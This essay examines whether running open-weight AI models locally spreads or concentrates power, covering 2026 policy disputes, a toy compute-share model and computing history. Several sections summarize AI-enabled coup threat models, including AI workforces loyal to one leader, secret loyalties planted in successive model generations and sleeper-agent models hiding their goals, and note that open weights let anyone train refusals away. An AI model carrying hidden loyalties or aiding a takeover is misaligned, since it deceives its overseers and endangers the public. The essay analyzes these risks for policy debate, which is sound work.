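# Does Running AI Models Locally Reduce or Increase the Concentration of Power?

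## What local models are and what concentrated power means

Most people who use large language models do so over the internet, on a company's machines. Some instead download a model and run it on their own computer. A local model is one that runs on hardware its user owns or directly controls. Supporters expect local models to free people from a handful of companies and governments. Critics answer that whoever owns the most chips will still hold the most power, and that a model nobody can supervise is easier to misuse. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the disagreement had set OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading American AI labs, against researchers, startups and open-model advocates.

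Much of the argument uses loosely defined terms. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, points out that people use "open models," "open-source models" and "open weights" interchangeably, often without defining any of them.

### One task, three ways

Suppose a journalist has forty pages of leaked emails in Portuguese and wants a translation and a summary.

A journalist who wants a set of emails summarized can paste them into a closed service such as ChatGPT or Claude. The emails go to a data center, where a model produces the summary and returns it to her. The model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, which it learned in training. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference. A model is closed if only its developer and the companies that host it have the weights, so the journalist can use it only by sending requests.

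She can send the emails to a hosted open model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the training data and code are public. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an example. Several cloud companies sell inference on their own copies of it, so the emails still travel to a data center, but not necessarily one that belongs to the model's developer.

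Or she can keep the emails on her own computer by running a model there. Gemma 4 12B, an open-weight model from Google, runs on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Gemma 4 12B squeezes multimodal AI onto a laptop*. Quantization lets a model fit on a smaller machine by storing each weight with fewer bits, which reduces precision and sometimes quality. Google says loading Gemma 4 12B takes 26.7 gigabytes of memory with 16 bits per weight and 6.7 gigabytes with 4 bits.

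An actor's inference capacity is how much model output it can produce in a given time, which is limited by chips, memory and electric power. The laptop can handle forty pages, but it can't translate the newspaper's whole archive by morning or answer questions from all the newspaper's readers at once.

| | Closed service | Hosted open model | Local model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can read the request | The developer and its cloud host | The host | The journalist, and anyone who gets into her laptop |
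| Who can refuse it | The developer, through training and through filters around the model | The host, through filters or contract terms | Nobody outside, though the model may decline because of its training |
| Who can change the model | The developer | The host | The journalist |
| Who can end access | The developer, its host, or a government that orders either to stop | The host, though the same weights may be available elsewhere | Nobody at a distance |

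Providers use the powers in the closed column every day. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that whoever serves a model remotely can monitor requests, limit their rate, block a user at any time and swap the underlying model without notice. Its lead author works at Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models. The model card in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports results on 80 coding tasks, some of which concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one task and triggered a fallback, in which a different model takes over, on 13. Ten tasks triggered a cybersecurity guard on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, Moonshot AI says, requests that Fable 5 refused under its usage policy went automatically to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Moonshot competes with both companies and built the coding test itself, so the rates are weak evidence about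 ordinary use, but they do show a provider refusing a request and changing the model within a single job.

Governments can intervene in closed models too, as the US government did when it pulled Fable 5 in June 2026. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) describes the episode.

Hosting companies also retire open models. Doubleword stopped accepting requests for Inkling, a large open model from the American lab Thinking Machines, on October 30, 2026. But Inkling's weights had been on Hugging Face since the model's release in July, as Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* announced, so a customer who depended on that exact model could look for another host. A customer of a retired closed model doesn't have that option. A user can also rent a cloud machine and install the weights there, an intermediate arrangement that Solaiman and colleagues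 count as a form of self-hosting. The user then decides which version runs, but the cloud company can still switch the machine off.

For the local column, Solaiman and colleagues list stable access to the same version with no outside dependency, and in the same passage they list the cost, which is that nobody can easily monitor what the user does. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate inference, makes the point more strongly: a model on a consumer machine with no network supervisor has no shared monitoring at all. The journalist's privacy and a criminal's privacy are the same technical fact. (Both also depend on the surrounding software sending nothing out.)

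### Open does not mean local

Many open models are far too large for a personal machine. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot AI recommends running it on 64 or more accelerators, the specialized chips that fill data centers. The download alone is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026), roughly a hundred times the memory of the journalist's laptop. Labs also keep releasing smaller open models, and some release both kinds. Thinking Machines' Inkling has close to a trillion weights, but in November 2026 the lab released a 26-billion-weight model that runs on a Mac with 32 gigabytes of memory (Faisal, 2026, *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini*).

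So the release of a large open model changes the position of companies that own or rent powerful hardware much more than that of individuals. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* points out that anyone with considerable computing resources can run K3 without dealing with its maker. Few are likely to do so, because analysts cited in Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue-sharing deals with US tech giants* expect the cost to deter most users. The article also describes the major cloud providers as still the main route to business customers. For nearly everyone, then, K3 is a hosted open model, and the host is in the same position as the developer of a closed model.

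### Three kinds of concentration

"Power" covers at least three different things in this debate, and a measure that reduces one can leave another as it was.

Market concentration means that a few firms hold most of a market and can set its terms. Training an advanced AI model takes vast resources and copying it takes few, and markets for such goods tend to end up with a small number of dominant companies, according to *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, an analysis by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. Open weights can make part of this market more competitive. Databricks and the chipmaker Nvidia both offer Kimi K3 or related models, so a buyer can compare them and switch. But each seller sets its own terms. Databricks forbids customers to use Kimi models to build a competing product, and Nvidia offers its trial copy under its own terms of service. A customer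 whom one host turns away can try another, but every host can still monitor how customers use the model and refuse to serve them.

Gatekeeping power is the ability to watch, refuse, change or cut off other people's use of a model. Even some opponents of open release worry about it. CSET quotes David Evan Harris, who opposes the release of what he calls unsecured AI, as saying it is important that "no single entity acts as a gatekeeper to the technology's use." Open weights can remove the developer's gatekeeping power altogether, which can benefit governments as well as private citizens. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) observes that the US government can run them on classified systems with no outside connection, no relationship with OpenAI and no usage policy to negotiate. OpenAI has no gatekeeping power over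 that use, but political power does not spread as a result. If anything, the state has one fewer outside party that could refuse it.

Political concentration means that a small group gains control over a state or society and others can no longer check its power. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar describes three ways AI might cause this. A group could use AI workers or AI-run weapons to seize an institution without needing many human supporters. Automation could make some actors rich enough to bypass existing institutions, while governments come to depend less on ordinary taxpayers. Or most people could lose the ability to understand events well enough to act together. The experts Hadshar consulted disagree about which of these matters most, and she also lists opposing forces, such as commercial competition that gives consumers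 ever better models. All this is theory about systems that mostly do not exist yet. Hadshar considers auditing models for secret loyalties to their makers a promising remedy. Such an audit might lower the chance of a coup, but it would not change the audited company's market share.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses the same distinction in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression, and he says that whether models have open weights is irrelevant to that fear. Anthropic sells closed models and gains when customers distrust open ones. The argument is still sound within its limits, because a state that trains a model in secret for its own police does not depend on anyone's release policy.

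### Where power can gather

Running a model at home removes some dependencies but not all of them. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), a proposal for training models on networks of small machines, lists six things that shape AI production: computing power, cloud infrastructure, specialized chips, data, talent and routes to market. For someone who wants to use a model, most of these fall into five layers.

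At the training layer, developers decide which models exist. Local users depend on what those developers choose to release, and if the releases stop, their models become outdated. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that being able to run someone else's model cheaply does not give a country the capacity to train one, or to adapt one to its own language and institutions. NTIA likewise thought open weights were unlikely to change the industry that makes the most advanced models, because computing power and other resources remain scarce. It also warned that open weights can make a market look more diverse than it is, because many companies may sell applications while a few control most of the computing power and skilled staff.

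An open release directly changes only the layer of weights. Once copies are out, the developer cannot recall them. How much anyone can do with a copy then depends on the layer of chips, so a cloud company can do far more than a laptop owner with the same weights.

Distribution software sits between the weights and the chips. It consists of the sites that store models, the file formats, and the programs that load a model and run it on a particular machine. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) studied llama.cpp, the most widely used of these programs, and concluded that running models locally widens participation while control shifts to hardware vendors, model distributors and the program's core maintainers.

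The last layer is rules, which include private contracts as well as laws. K3's license lets anyone download the model, but a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to resell it as a cloud service. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Public rules can either reduce or increase the concentration of power. Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, thinks safety scrutiny of open models could turn into regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competitors.

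### A question that evidence can answer

Whether local models reduce the concentration of power depends on the alternative they are compared with, the kind of power in question, and how capable the models are. A testable version of the question has to specify all three.

What the journalist gains by running a model on her laptop depends on what she would otherwise use. If she leaves a closed service, she escapes both the developer and its host. If she leaves a hosted open model, she escapes only the host, which she could have replaced anyway. If no provider would serve her, the laptop gives her access to a model she otherwise wouldn't have. The harm from releasing a model should also be compared with the alternative. The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools, and it can be small even when the total harm is large.

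A way out is useful only if it leads to a model that can do the job. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and the capability gap is the number of months an open or local model takes to match it. Moonshot AI conceded in July 2026 that its K3 model trailed the strongest closed models, and K3 is much too big for a laptop. The gap hardly matters for translating emails. But if a user is refused help with work that only a frontier model can do, a local model is no substitute until it catches up, and by then newer frontier models will probably be more capable.

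What to measure depends on the kind of power. Gatekeeping depends partly on whether a person has any working copy of a model. Political power may depend much more on how many copies one can run, because a group that can run a million copies has a workforce rather than a single assistant.

The evidence is uneven. Theoretical arguments can show the conditions under which wider access checks power, but not whether those conditions hold. We know who ended up in control after earlier shifts in computing, although a personal computer in 1985 did not become more capable of doing its owner's job every few months, as AI models do. Right-to-repair fights test whether legal rights over a device change what its maker does, but they involve tractors and phones, whose makers had no reason to fear that their products could help cause a pandemic.

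Hardware measurements are the firmest evidence. They show which models fit on which machines and who owns the chips, but not what the owners will do with them. Studies of software can trace who develops it. Lee and colleagues examined 7,681 merged code changes to llama.cpp, but caution that such counts do not directly measure adoption. Usage data is also incomplete, because a downloaded model may never be used and a model running on a disconnected laptop sends no data. Cases in which a provider cut off users' access show what those users did next, but these cases are few and not a random sample.

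Misuse experiments can estimate marginal risk under controlled conditions, but only for the models and volunteers tested. Records of real incidents cover actual misuse, but they overrepresent closed services, where a company keeps logs and can look for abuse. A low count of known crimes involving local models could mean that few people commit them or that few get caught.

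## Theoretical arguments for and against wider access as a check on power

Both sides argued their case publicly in July and August 2026, after Kimi K3 came close to the best American models for much less money. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that the Trump administration was weighing action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs suspected of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In June, Anthropic had proposed giving the government authority to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), David Sacks drew a different lesson from K3, arguing that American regulation could give Chinese developers a competitive opening.

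### The dispute of July and August 2026

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter published by a group of companies on July 24, urges Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 signatories on the first day, with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic absent. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. By August 2 the letter had 235 signatories, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, and a later copy lists more than 270. Many of them sell the chips and cloud services that open models run on, so they gain when more companies run their own models.

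The signatories' claims about power are mostly economic. They write that open weights create competition among model developers and among sellers of chips, cloud services and applications, and that customers who hold the weights can't be locked in to one provider. They also argue that openness helps safety, because relying on a few closed models creates a few points of failure, whereas a broad community can examine an open model and fix the flaws it finds. They concede that modified copies of a released model are hard to trace. The letter does not discuss coups or the capture of a state.

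Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on July 27 that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases." He wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, along with tighter controls on chip exports and action against large-scale distillation. He disagreed with the letter on two points, doubting that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

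The argument about power itself came in August from Gavin Baker, who manages Atreides Management, an investment firm that signed the letter. On *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, Baker said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World* reported that Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic employee, called this completely false, and that Baker thanked him for setting the record straight. Baker kept to his larger complaint, however. According to TechFeed's summary, he held that the only two options for a dangerous AI are to concentrate it in a few companies and politicians or to spread it as widely as possible, and he thought history gives little reason to bet on benevolent absolute power.

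On August 15 Amodei called this a false choice. He wrote that fair institutions can also decentralize power, as courts do when they protect vulnerable people better than a mob would. He also denied that regulation has to favor the largest firms, citing California's SB 53, an AI safety law that Anthropic supported and that exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He argued that AI tends to concentrate power whatever the rules are, because models improve as developers put more resources into them. In his view, open weights help somewhat, but they "simply shift the concentration somewhat to those with the most compute and chips," by which he meant roughly the frontier labs and perhaps the hardware providers.

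In his reply, Sacks addressed the point about regulation but not the one about chips. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI,'*, quotes him as warning that a regulator would create long queues of models awaiting approval and handicap the United States against China. Sacks also wrote that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize."

Amodei's claim is milder than the slogan that open models only move power around. A release lets more owners of large data centers run the model at scale, and nobody who could already run it loses that ability. It therefore increases the number of powerful actors, though perhaps only by a few. But when the model is free, hardware becomes the scarce resource and its sellers can charge more, so an open release could increase concentration in the chip market.

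### The case for access

None of the participants lays out the case for access as a formal argument, but together their texts supply the steps:

1. Users who can leave a provider limit the terms it can impose.
2. Rivals with similar tools can resist a group that tries to seize power.
3. Outsiders who hold a model's weights can inspect it for flaws and hidden loyalties.
4. Therefore, releasing weights makes power harder to concentrate.

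The easiest claim to defend is that open models limit a provider's power by giving its customers somewhere else to go. Suppose a closed service is worth $100 a month to a small firm, and an open model would be worth $70 after the cost of running it. The firm will stay with the closed service as long as the price, plus the dollar value of any inconvenience, is less than $30. Without an open model, it would stay for anything under $100. The provider therefore has to treat customers better, even those who never leave. But this protection shrinks as the capability gap grows. If the open model is worth only $20 to the firm, the limit rises from $30 to $80.

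Policies, as well as prices, can make users dissatisfied with a provider. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* describes developers who began to doubt every closed provider after Anthropic introduced a mandatory 30-day data retention policy for Claude Fable 5. A firm that cannot let another company store its data for a month has a reason to want an alternative, regardless of price.

Customers' ability to leave a company limits how it treats them, but does much less to limit how the company uses its own models internally. A lab whose executives wanted to use AI to influence an election or plan a coup would not need any customer's consent. Losing customers would eventually leave the lab with less money for chips, but the harm could happen before then.

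For political power, then, the case for wider access depends mostly on the claim that rivals can resist. Mark Zuckerberg made the fullest version of this argument on August 10 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. Meta is building AI agents for consumers, so it has a commercial interest in promoting AI for individuals. Zuckerberg asks readers to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer, one far beyond human ability. That person could win in court even when wrong, but if everybody had such a lawyer, cases would again be decided on their merits. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity, where a single owner of a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but universal access would let everyone harden their systems.

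The lawyer example works partly because a judge gives each side its turn, limits the length of the filings and enforces the ruling, so a litigant with a thousand lawyers can't win simply by outnumbering a litigant with one. Without a court, the side with more copies has the advantage again. Amodei's remark about institutions is relevant here, because equal tools produce fair outcomes more reliably when some institution stops the larger party from using its size.

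Zuckerberg expects wide access to be safe because police and militaries will have more compute than criminals, and so will get more intelligence from the same models. That may well be right about criminals, but a government that turned on its citizens would have the same advantage over those who resisted. He addresses government tyranny separately, with privacy protections and a presumption that individuals should have access, but neither changes who has more compute.

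Wide access, as Zuckerberg uses the phrase, does not always mean local models. Meta plans to offer agents free to billions of people and to auction extra compute. Zuckerberg also promises a private mode that even Meta cannot see into, and says Meta will resume releasing some open models. Agents that run in Meta's data centers could still spread AI's benefits widely, but Meta would decide when to turn them off.

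*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay begun after a discussion with OpenAI's Sam Altman, argues that distributing AI's power has to be part of how developers build and deploy the technology from the start, since people who centralize power in order to spread it later may never spread it. The essay credits the United States' 250-year survival to checks and balances rather than to the virtue of its presidents. This is a good reason to distrust plans that postpone distribution, but it doesn't settle whether to distribute weights, chips or legal rights.

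The owners of all these AI systems also might not control them, and a balance among agents protects people only if the agents do what their owners want. The newsletter Platformer objected that Zuckerberg recasts AI safety as a matter of distributing power instead of controlling the systems. His essay argues that if billions of people use and scrutinize personal agents, developers will have solved the problem of aligning agents with their users. This does not follow, because people adopt plenty of products whose faults they cannot see.

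### Three routes to a coup, and what open weights do to them

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by the research organization Forethought, gives a more precise account of how a few people might use AI to take over a state. It focuses on AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. It identifies three risk factors: AI workers loyal to a single leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to capabilities that would help someone seize power. It states that all three require systems far more advanced than those of 2025. The discussion of open weights that follows applies this framework.

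Open weights help least against the risk that loyal AI workers would free a leader from depending on people who might refuse an order. In one scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a military trains robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority when they conflict. Publishing another model's weights would not fix the robots' instructions. It might even help the leader, who could train a capable open model for obedience without asking a developer. Constitutional limits and military purchasing rules matter much more for this risk.

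Inspection could help outsiders detect secret loyalties in AI models. Forethought describes a scenario in which a chief executive tells an AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. That generation designs its successors the same way, and some of them eventually end up inside military systems. If outsiders had the weights, they could test the model as much as they liked, look at its internal activity, and keep an unchanged copy to compare with later versions. They can't do all of that through a service whose owner may replace the model at any time.

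But model weights can't be read like source code, so looking through the file won't reveal a hidden loyalty. The paper cites existing demonstrations of "sleeper agents," models that hide their real goals until they have a chance to act, and predicts that detection will be very difficult. Outsiders can also inspect only what a developer has released, and a company could publish an honest model while selling the army a different one. The best reply in favor of openness is that it makes hiding a loyalty riskier, since a plotter can't know which tests outsiders will invent later. An institution that can choose among models from several developers also need not depend on any one developer's honesty, though that benefit disappears if all the developers build on the same compromised release.

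Exclusive access is the factor that open weights affect most directly. If anyone can download a model that plans, persuades and hacks as well as the leading lab's, nobody has exclusive access to those skills. But gaps in capability and quantity would remain. The paper warns that the capability gap could widen quickly, because a lab whose AI can do its own AI research might pull far ahead. It also estimates that by 2030, AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain, each working around the clock, while a citizen might have one.

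### A toy model of power shares

A small calculation separates the effect of weights from the effect of chips. It is purely illustrative, and the numbers are not estimates. Let each actor's strength be its share of the world's compute multiplied by the quality of its model. An actor's effective share is its strength divided by the total strength of everyone. If one actor has a fraction *c* of the compute and a model *q* times as good as its rivals', its effective share is

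*cq* / (*cq* + 1 − *c*).

Suppose the actor has 80% of the compute and a model twice as good as anyone else's. Its strength is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Its rivals' combined strength is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. So it holds 1.6 out of 1.8, or 89% of the total strength.

| What rivals obtain | Strong actor's compute | Strong actor's model, relative to rivals' | Strong actor's effective share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
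| Nothing new | 80% | 2 times as good | 89% |
| A model three-quarters as good as the leader's | 80% | 1.33 times as good | 84% |
| An equally good model | 80% | Equal | 80% |
| Equal compute, but no better model | 50% | 2 times as good | 67% |
| Equal compute and an equally good model | 50% | Equal | 50% |

The table supports both sides. If the leader's weights become public, the rivals' share nearly doubles, from 11% to 20%, but the leader still has four-fifths. The leader's initial 8-to-1 lead is a 4-to-1 advantage in compute times a 2-to-1 advantage in quality, and releasing the weights removes only the quality advantage. In this model, sharing the weights can therefore never push the leader below its share of the compute, which is Amodei's point in arithmetic.

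Releasing a model's weights reduces the leader's share of capacity more when its lead comes mainly from model quality than when it comes mainly from chips. Zuckerberg worries that a self-improving AI might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each unit of power. By the formula, a lab with that advantage and only 10% of the world's compute would hold 92% of effective capacity. If everyone else obtained the improved model, the lab's share would fall back to 10%. But a lab with a hundredfold advantage would have a strong incentive to keep the model to itself. Zuckerberg calls labs that train powerful models and keep them for themselves the most dangerous scenario.

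The formula also shows how openness can benefit the strong. A challenger with 20% of the compute and a model twice as good as the incumbent's holds 33% of effective capacity. If it publishes the weights, the incumbent downloads them, and the challenger's share drops to 20%. In general, publishing the best model moves each actor's share of effective capacity toward its share of the compute. Supporters of openness can reply that the richest actor usually has the best model already and therefore gains least from a release. That is a fair reply where the leading lab also owns the most chips, but not where a government or cloud company has enormous data centers and a mediocre model.

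Rivals can also catch up without anyone's weights if the leader slows down. Amodei argued in August that policies that slow the best models but leave those behind free to catch up help challengers, including open ones. He had already signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 28 statement in which 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support work on ways to pace automated AI development, as Willison describes. In the toy model, such a slowdown lowers *q* but doesn't change *c*, so it has the same limit that Amodei finds in open weights.

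The best reply to the argument from scarce compute is to spread compute as well as models. The July letter calls on policymakers to expand access to compute for startups and researchers. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Databricks co-founder Andy Konwinski compares AI with railroads and electricity, which he writes reordered society around new infrastructure and changed who could take part and who accumulated power. If the comparison holds, a free model is of little use to a person with little hardware. Scarcity is then a reason to expand access to compute alongside open weights rather than give up open weights, because power would be even more concentrated if chips were scarce and models were closed.

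The toy model treats two copies of a weak model as equal to one copy of a model twice as good, which is often false. For example, a thousand copies of a weak model may never find a software flaw that one copy of a strong model finds in an hour. There is also no agreed unit for measuring whether one model is "twice as good" as another.

It also leaves out thresholds. *AI-Enabled Coups* notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. An actor might therefore win with far less than 80%, or rivals might stop it with 20% if that were enough to protect the army's communications. The outcome in such cases depends on whether someone has passed a certain level, and that level can't be determined from the shares.

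The formula also leaves out coordination. It combines the rivals into one group, but a leader's 80% is under one chain of command, while the remaining 20% may belong to thousands of companies, universities and individuals who disagree with one another and may not even know that a power grab is happening. On the other hand, a central force has to control many places at once, and resisters can sometimes succeed by making one of them unmanageable.

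Many tasks also need only a little capacity. If the journalist's laptop model helps her expose a minister, it hardly matters that the minister's allies own a million times as many chips. The same goes for a union checking a contract or a dissident translating a banned book. Amodei's claim is about contests in which more capacity wins. It doesn't show that a local model is useless to someone who mainly needs a provider not to read, refuse or report the request.

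### Rules that anyone can remove

A closed model may refuse to help plan a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to write such refusals into the documents that describe how their models should behave, and to protect versions that lack these refusals even from their own senior executives. Open weights undermine this defense because anyone who has them can train the model until it stops refusing, and the developer cannot intervene.

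How much open weights add to this danger depends on who is plotting the coup. The paper identifies leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. Open weights add little for a lab's chief executive, who may be able to get a model without safeguards even if none is publicly released. They add more for a general or president who has plenty of chips but no lab, and whose AI supplier would refuse to help. With an open model, the supplier's refusal would no longer matter, which removes one of the few remaining points at which a private citizen could obstruct the plan.

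The reply is that being able to remove a model's rules also helps the plotter's opponents. A government that had seized power could order every AI company to refuse or report requests from the resistance, but it could not alter or monitor a model already on someone's disconnected laptop. The government could still run far more copies in a data center than the resistance could on laptops, so it gains more where the struggle depends on the number of copies. Laptops may be enough for private planning, secure messages or getting the truth out.

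### How wide access could lead to central control

Spreading a tool might increase the central government's power, though the argument so far assumes it would not. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave a reason to think so in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His main example is an imagined history in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials. Cities could not survive long, because among millions of people a few would use the weapon.

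Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition." In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent a small minority from doing what nearly everyone condemns, no authority can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. As a remedy for weapons of mass destruction that are easy to make, he examines extremely effective preventive policing. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, which software and human officers monitor for signs of a forbidden act. He does not recommend building this system now, and he recognizes that a tyrant could abuse it, but he claims that in a sufficiently vulnerable world the alternative might be worse.

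A hypothetical example shows how wide access to dangerous tools could create pressure for mass surveillance. If a million people own a tool that could start a pandemic, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. To bring that down to 1%, the authorities would have to stop 99 of every 100 attempts, which means watching nearly everyone who has the tool. Limiting ownership to 10,000 people would achieve the same 1% without stopping any attempts. This is the case for restricting a dangerous model before its release, because a government that controls a few developers may not have to monitor a million private computers.

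Applied to open models, the argument implies that releasing weights to prevent a concentration of power could end up causing one. If someone used the weights for an atrocity, frightened voters might accept surveillance that they would have rejected earlier, and the state could end up with more power over individuals than a few closed AI companies would have had. An attack that made people afraid could have this effect even if it came nowhere close to ending civilization.

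The main disagreement is over whether any AI model would be a black ball. Amodei thinks biology might provide one. In his July reply, he describes a capable model that helps attackers quickly weaponize a virus from widely available materials, while defending against it takes years even in the best case. Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so on a significant scale. He would control the physical materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge. He would also speed up the approval of treatments and change course if harmful examples begin to appear.

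Controlling materials is a credible safeguard if making a pathogen requires something rare, but not in the case Amodei describes, where the ingredients are common. Waiting for examples works for dangers that begin small, such as fraud. It is a poor plan for a pandemic, because the first example could be the catastrophe. The long record of restraint is some evidence that few people want to cause mass death, but weaker evidence about what those few would do if the work no longer required expertise.

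The programmer known as antirez gave Amodei a different answer. He thinks AI may soon be very dangerous, but regards open weights as the mildest of the risks. He argues that the first serious incident will probably happen inside a frontier lab, while staff are testing a new model or when someone with early access makes a mistake. Closed labs do usually reach a new capability first, so restricting open releases would not reduce that danger. It would still affect how many people have the capability a year later, which is what Bostrom's argument depends on.

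Bostrom's argument is also much less useful once a model's weights have been released. Before release, a government can test the model by dealing with one company. Afterward, it would have to search private machines for copies to take the model back, which is a step toward the surveillance that the restriction was supposed to make unnecessary. Testing before release avoids this but gives the tester gatekeeping power. Sacks objects to this power when he complains about queues and approvals. Amodei's proposal limits it by exempting less capable models, such as those from startups and academia. How many local models a test would affect therefore depends on where the government sets the threshold and on whether foreign developers, whose weights Americans can download just as easily, agree to take the test.

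## What earlier shifts in computing did to power

The open letter that Microsoft and other companies signed in July 2026 begins with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose shared code now supports most of the internet. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the same comparison when he posted the letter, according to Lichtenberg's *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (2026). The comparison is fair about the code, but it leaves out who came to own the computers that run it. Control over computing and communications has also become less centralized at other times, with different results.

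### From IBM's mainframes to Microsoft's PCs

In the early 1950s, companies that processed data by machine usually rented their equipment from IBM. The US government sued IBM in 1952. According to the Department of Justice's *United States Memorandum in Support of Judgment Termination* (1996), the complaint alleged that IBM refused to sell its tabulating machines, which sorted and counted punched cards, and charged a single price for rental and repair. IBM allegedly limited how customers could use the machines and restricted attachments, alterations and experiments. If a customer experimented anyway and invented something, IBM allegedly claimed rights in the invention. By 1955 it had a lease-only policy for computers too. IBM settled, so no court tested these allegations, but they describe gatekeeping power over equipment in the customer's own building.

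IBM's settlement with the US government required it to offer its machines for sale as well as for lease (Department of Justice, 1956). IBM also had to supply spare parts and repair manuals, much as some manufacturers must now do under right-to-repair laws. It could no longer require customers to say what they used their computers for. In 1996 the Department of Justice agreed to phase out the remaining terms by July 2001.

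Customers who owned their machines still depended on the manufacturers, most of which supplied software with the hardware at no separate charge. The Computer History Museum's *Software Becomes a Product* explains that free programs gave customers a reason to buy IBM hardware and undercut the independent companies that were trying to sell software. In December 1968 IBM announced that it would price software separately, which became known as unbundling. *Development and Structure of the International Software Industry, 1950-1990* (Campbell-Kelly, 1995) shows that the market responded quickly. By late 1968 the firm Informatics had sold only 44 copies of Mark IV, a $30,000 file-management program, but it had 170 installations by the following spring and 600 by 1973. By 1972, 81 vendors were offering 275 packages to life insurers alone.

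Free software therefore helped IBM, a hardware company, keep its hold on the market. Chipmakers that promote free AI models today have a similar motive. The parallel is loose because IBM's programs tied customers to IBM machines, while open weights can run on chips from several makers.

It is unclear how much antitrust law contributed to unbundling. Campbell-Kelly writes that nobody has established whether IBM acted on commercial judgment or under legal pressure. Software had grown from about a twentieth of IBM's research and development costs in 1960 to about a third in 1969, which gave the company a good commercial reason to charge for it. But in the Computer History Museum's *Grad, Burton and Hugh Williams oral history* (1985), two members of IBM's unbundling task force recalled, 17 years after the event, that the company first saw unbundling as a legal necessity and only later as a business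 opportunity.

Personal computing began in 1975, when hobbyists could order the Altair, a kit computer programmed with hand switches. It did nothing useful, and the established software firms ignored it, which left room for newcomers. VisiCalc, the spreadsheet that gave many businesses a reason to buy an Apple II, reportedly cost $500 to launch in 1979, and thousands of two- or three-person companies entered the software business. By Campbell-Kelly's account, this open period lasted until about 1981. Two years later, 35,000 products were competing for about 200 places on a typical computer store's shelves. Lotus spent about $1 million developing its 1-2-3 spreadsheet and a reported $2.5 million launching it. VisiCalc's publisher lost its independence in 1985.

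*Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) describes IBM's early success in personal computers and its later loss of the technical lead. IBM's chief executive let a group in Boca Raton, Florida, ignore company rules, buy parts from outside suppliers and share technical details so that other firms could make compatible products. The IBM PC came out in 1981, and by 1984 the PC division's revenue exceeded $4 billion, which would have made it the world's third-largest computer company on its own. But IBM's mainframe managers feared that the division's public mistakes would damage the company's reputation for reliability, and the division lost its autonomy in early 1985. From 1986, manufacturers of PC copies, or clones, took the technical lead.

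Buyers benefited when other companies copied the IBM PC. Copeland and Shapiro found in *The Impact of Competition on Technology Adoption* that makers of IBM-compatible machines adopted new technology more often than Apple did, and that their prices fell faster over each product's life. The IBM PC and its clones took nine-tenths of the personal computer market, according to Campbell-Kelly.

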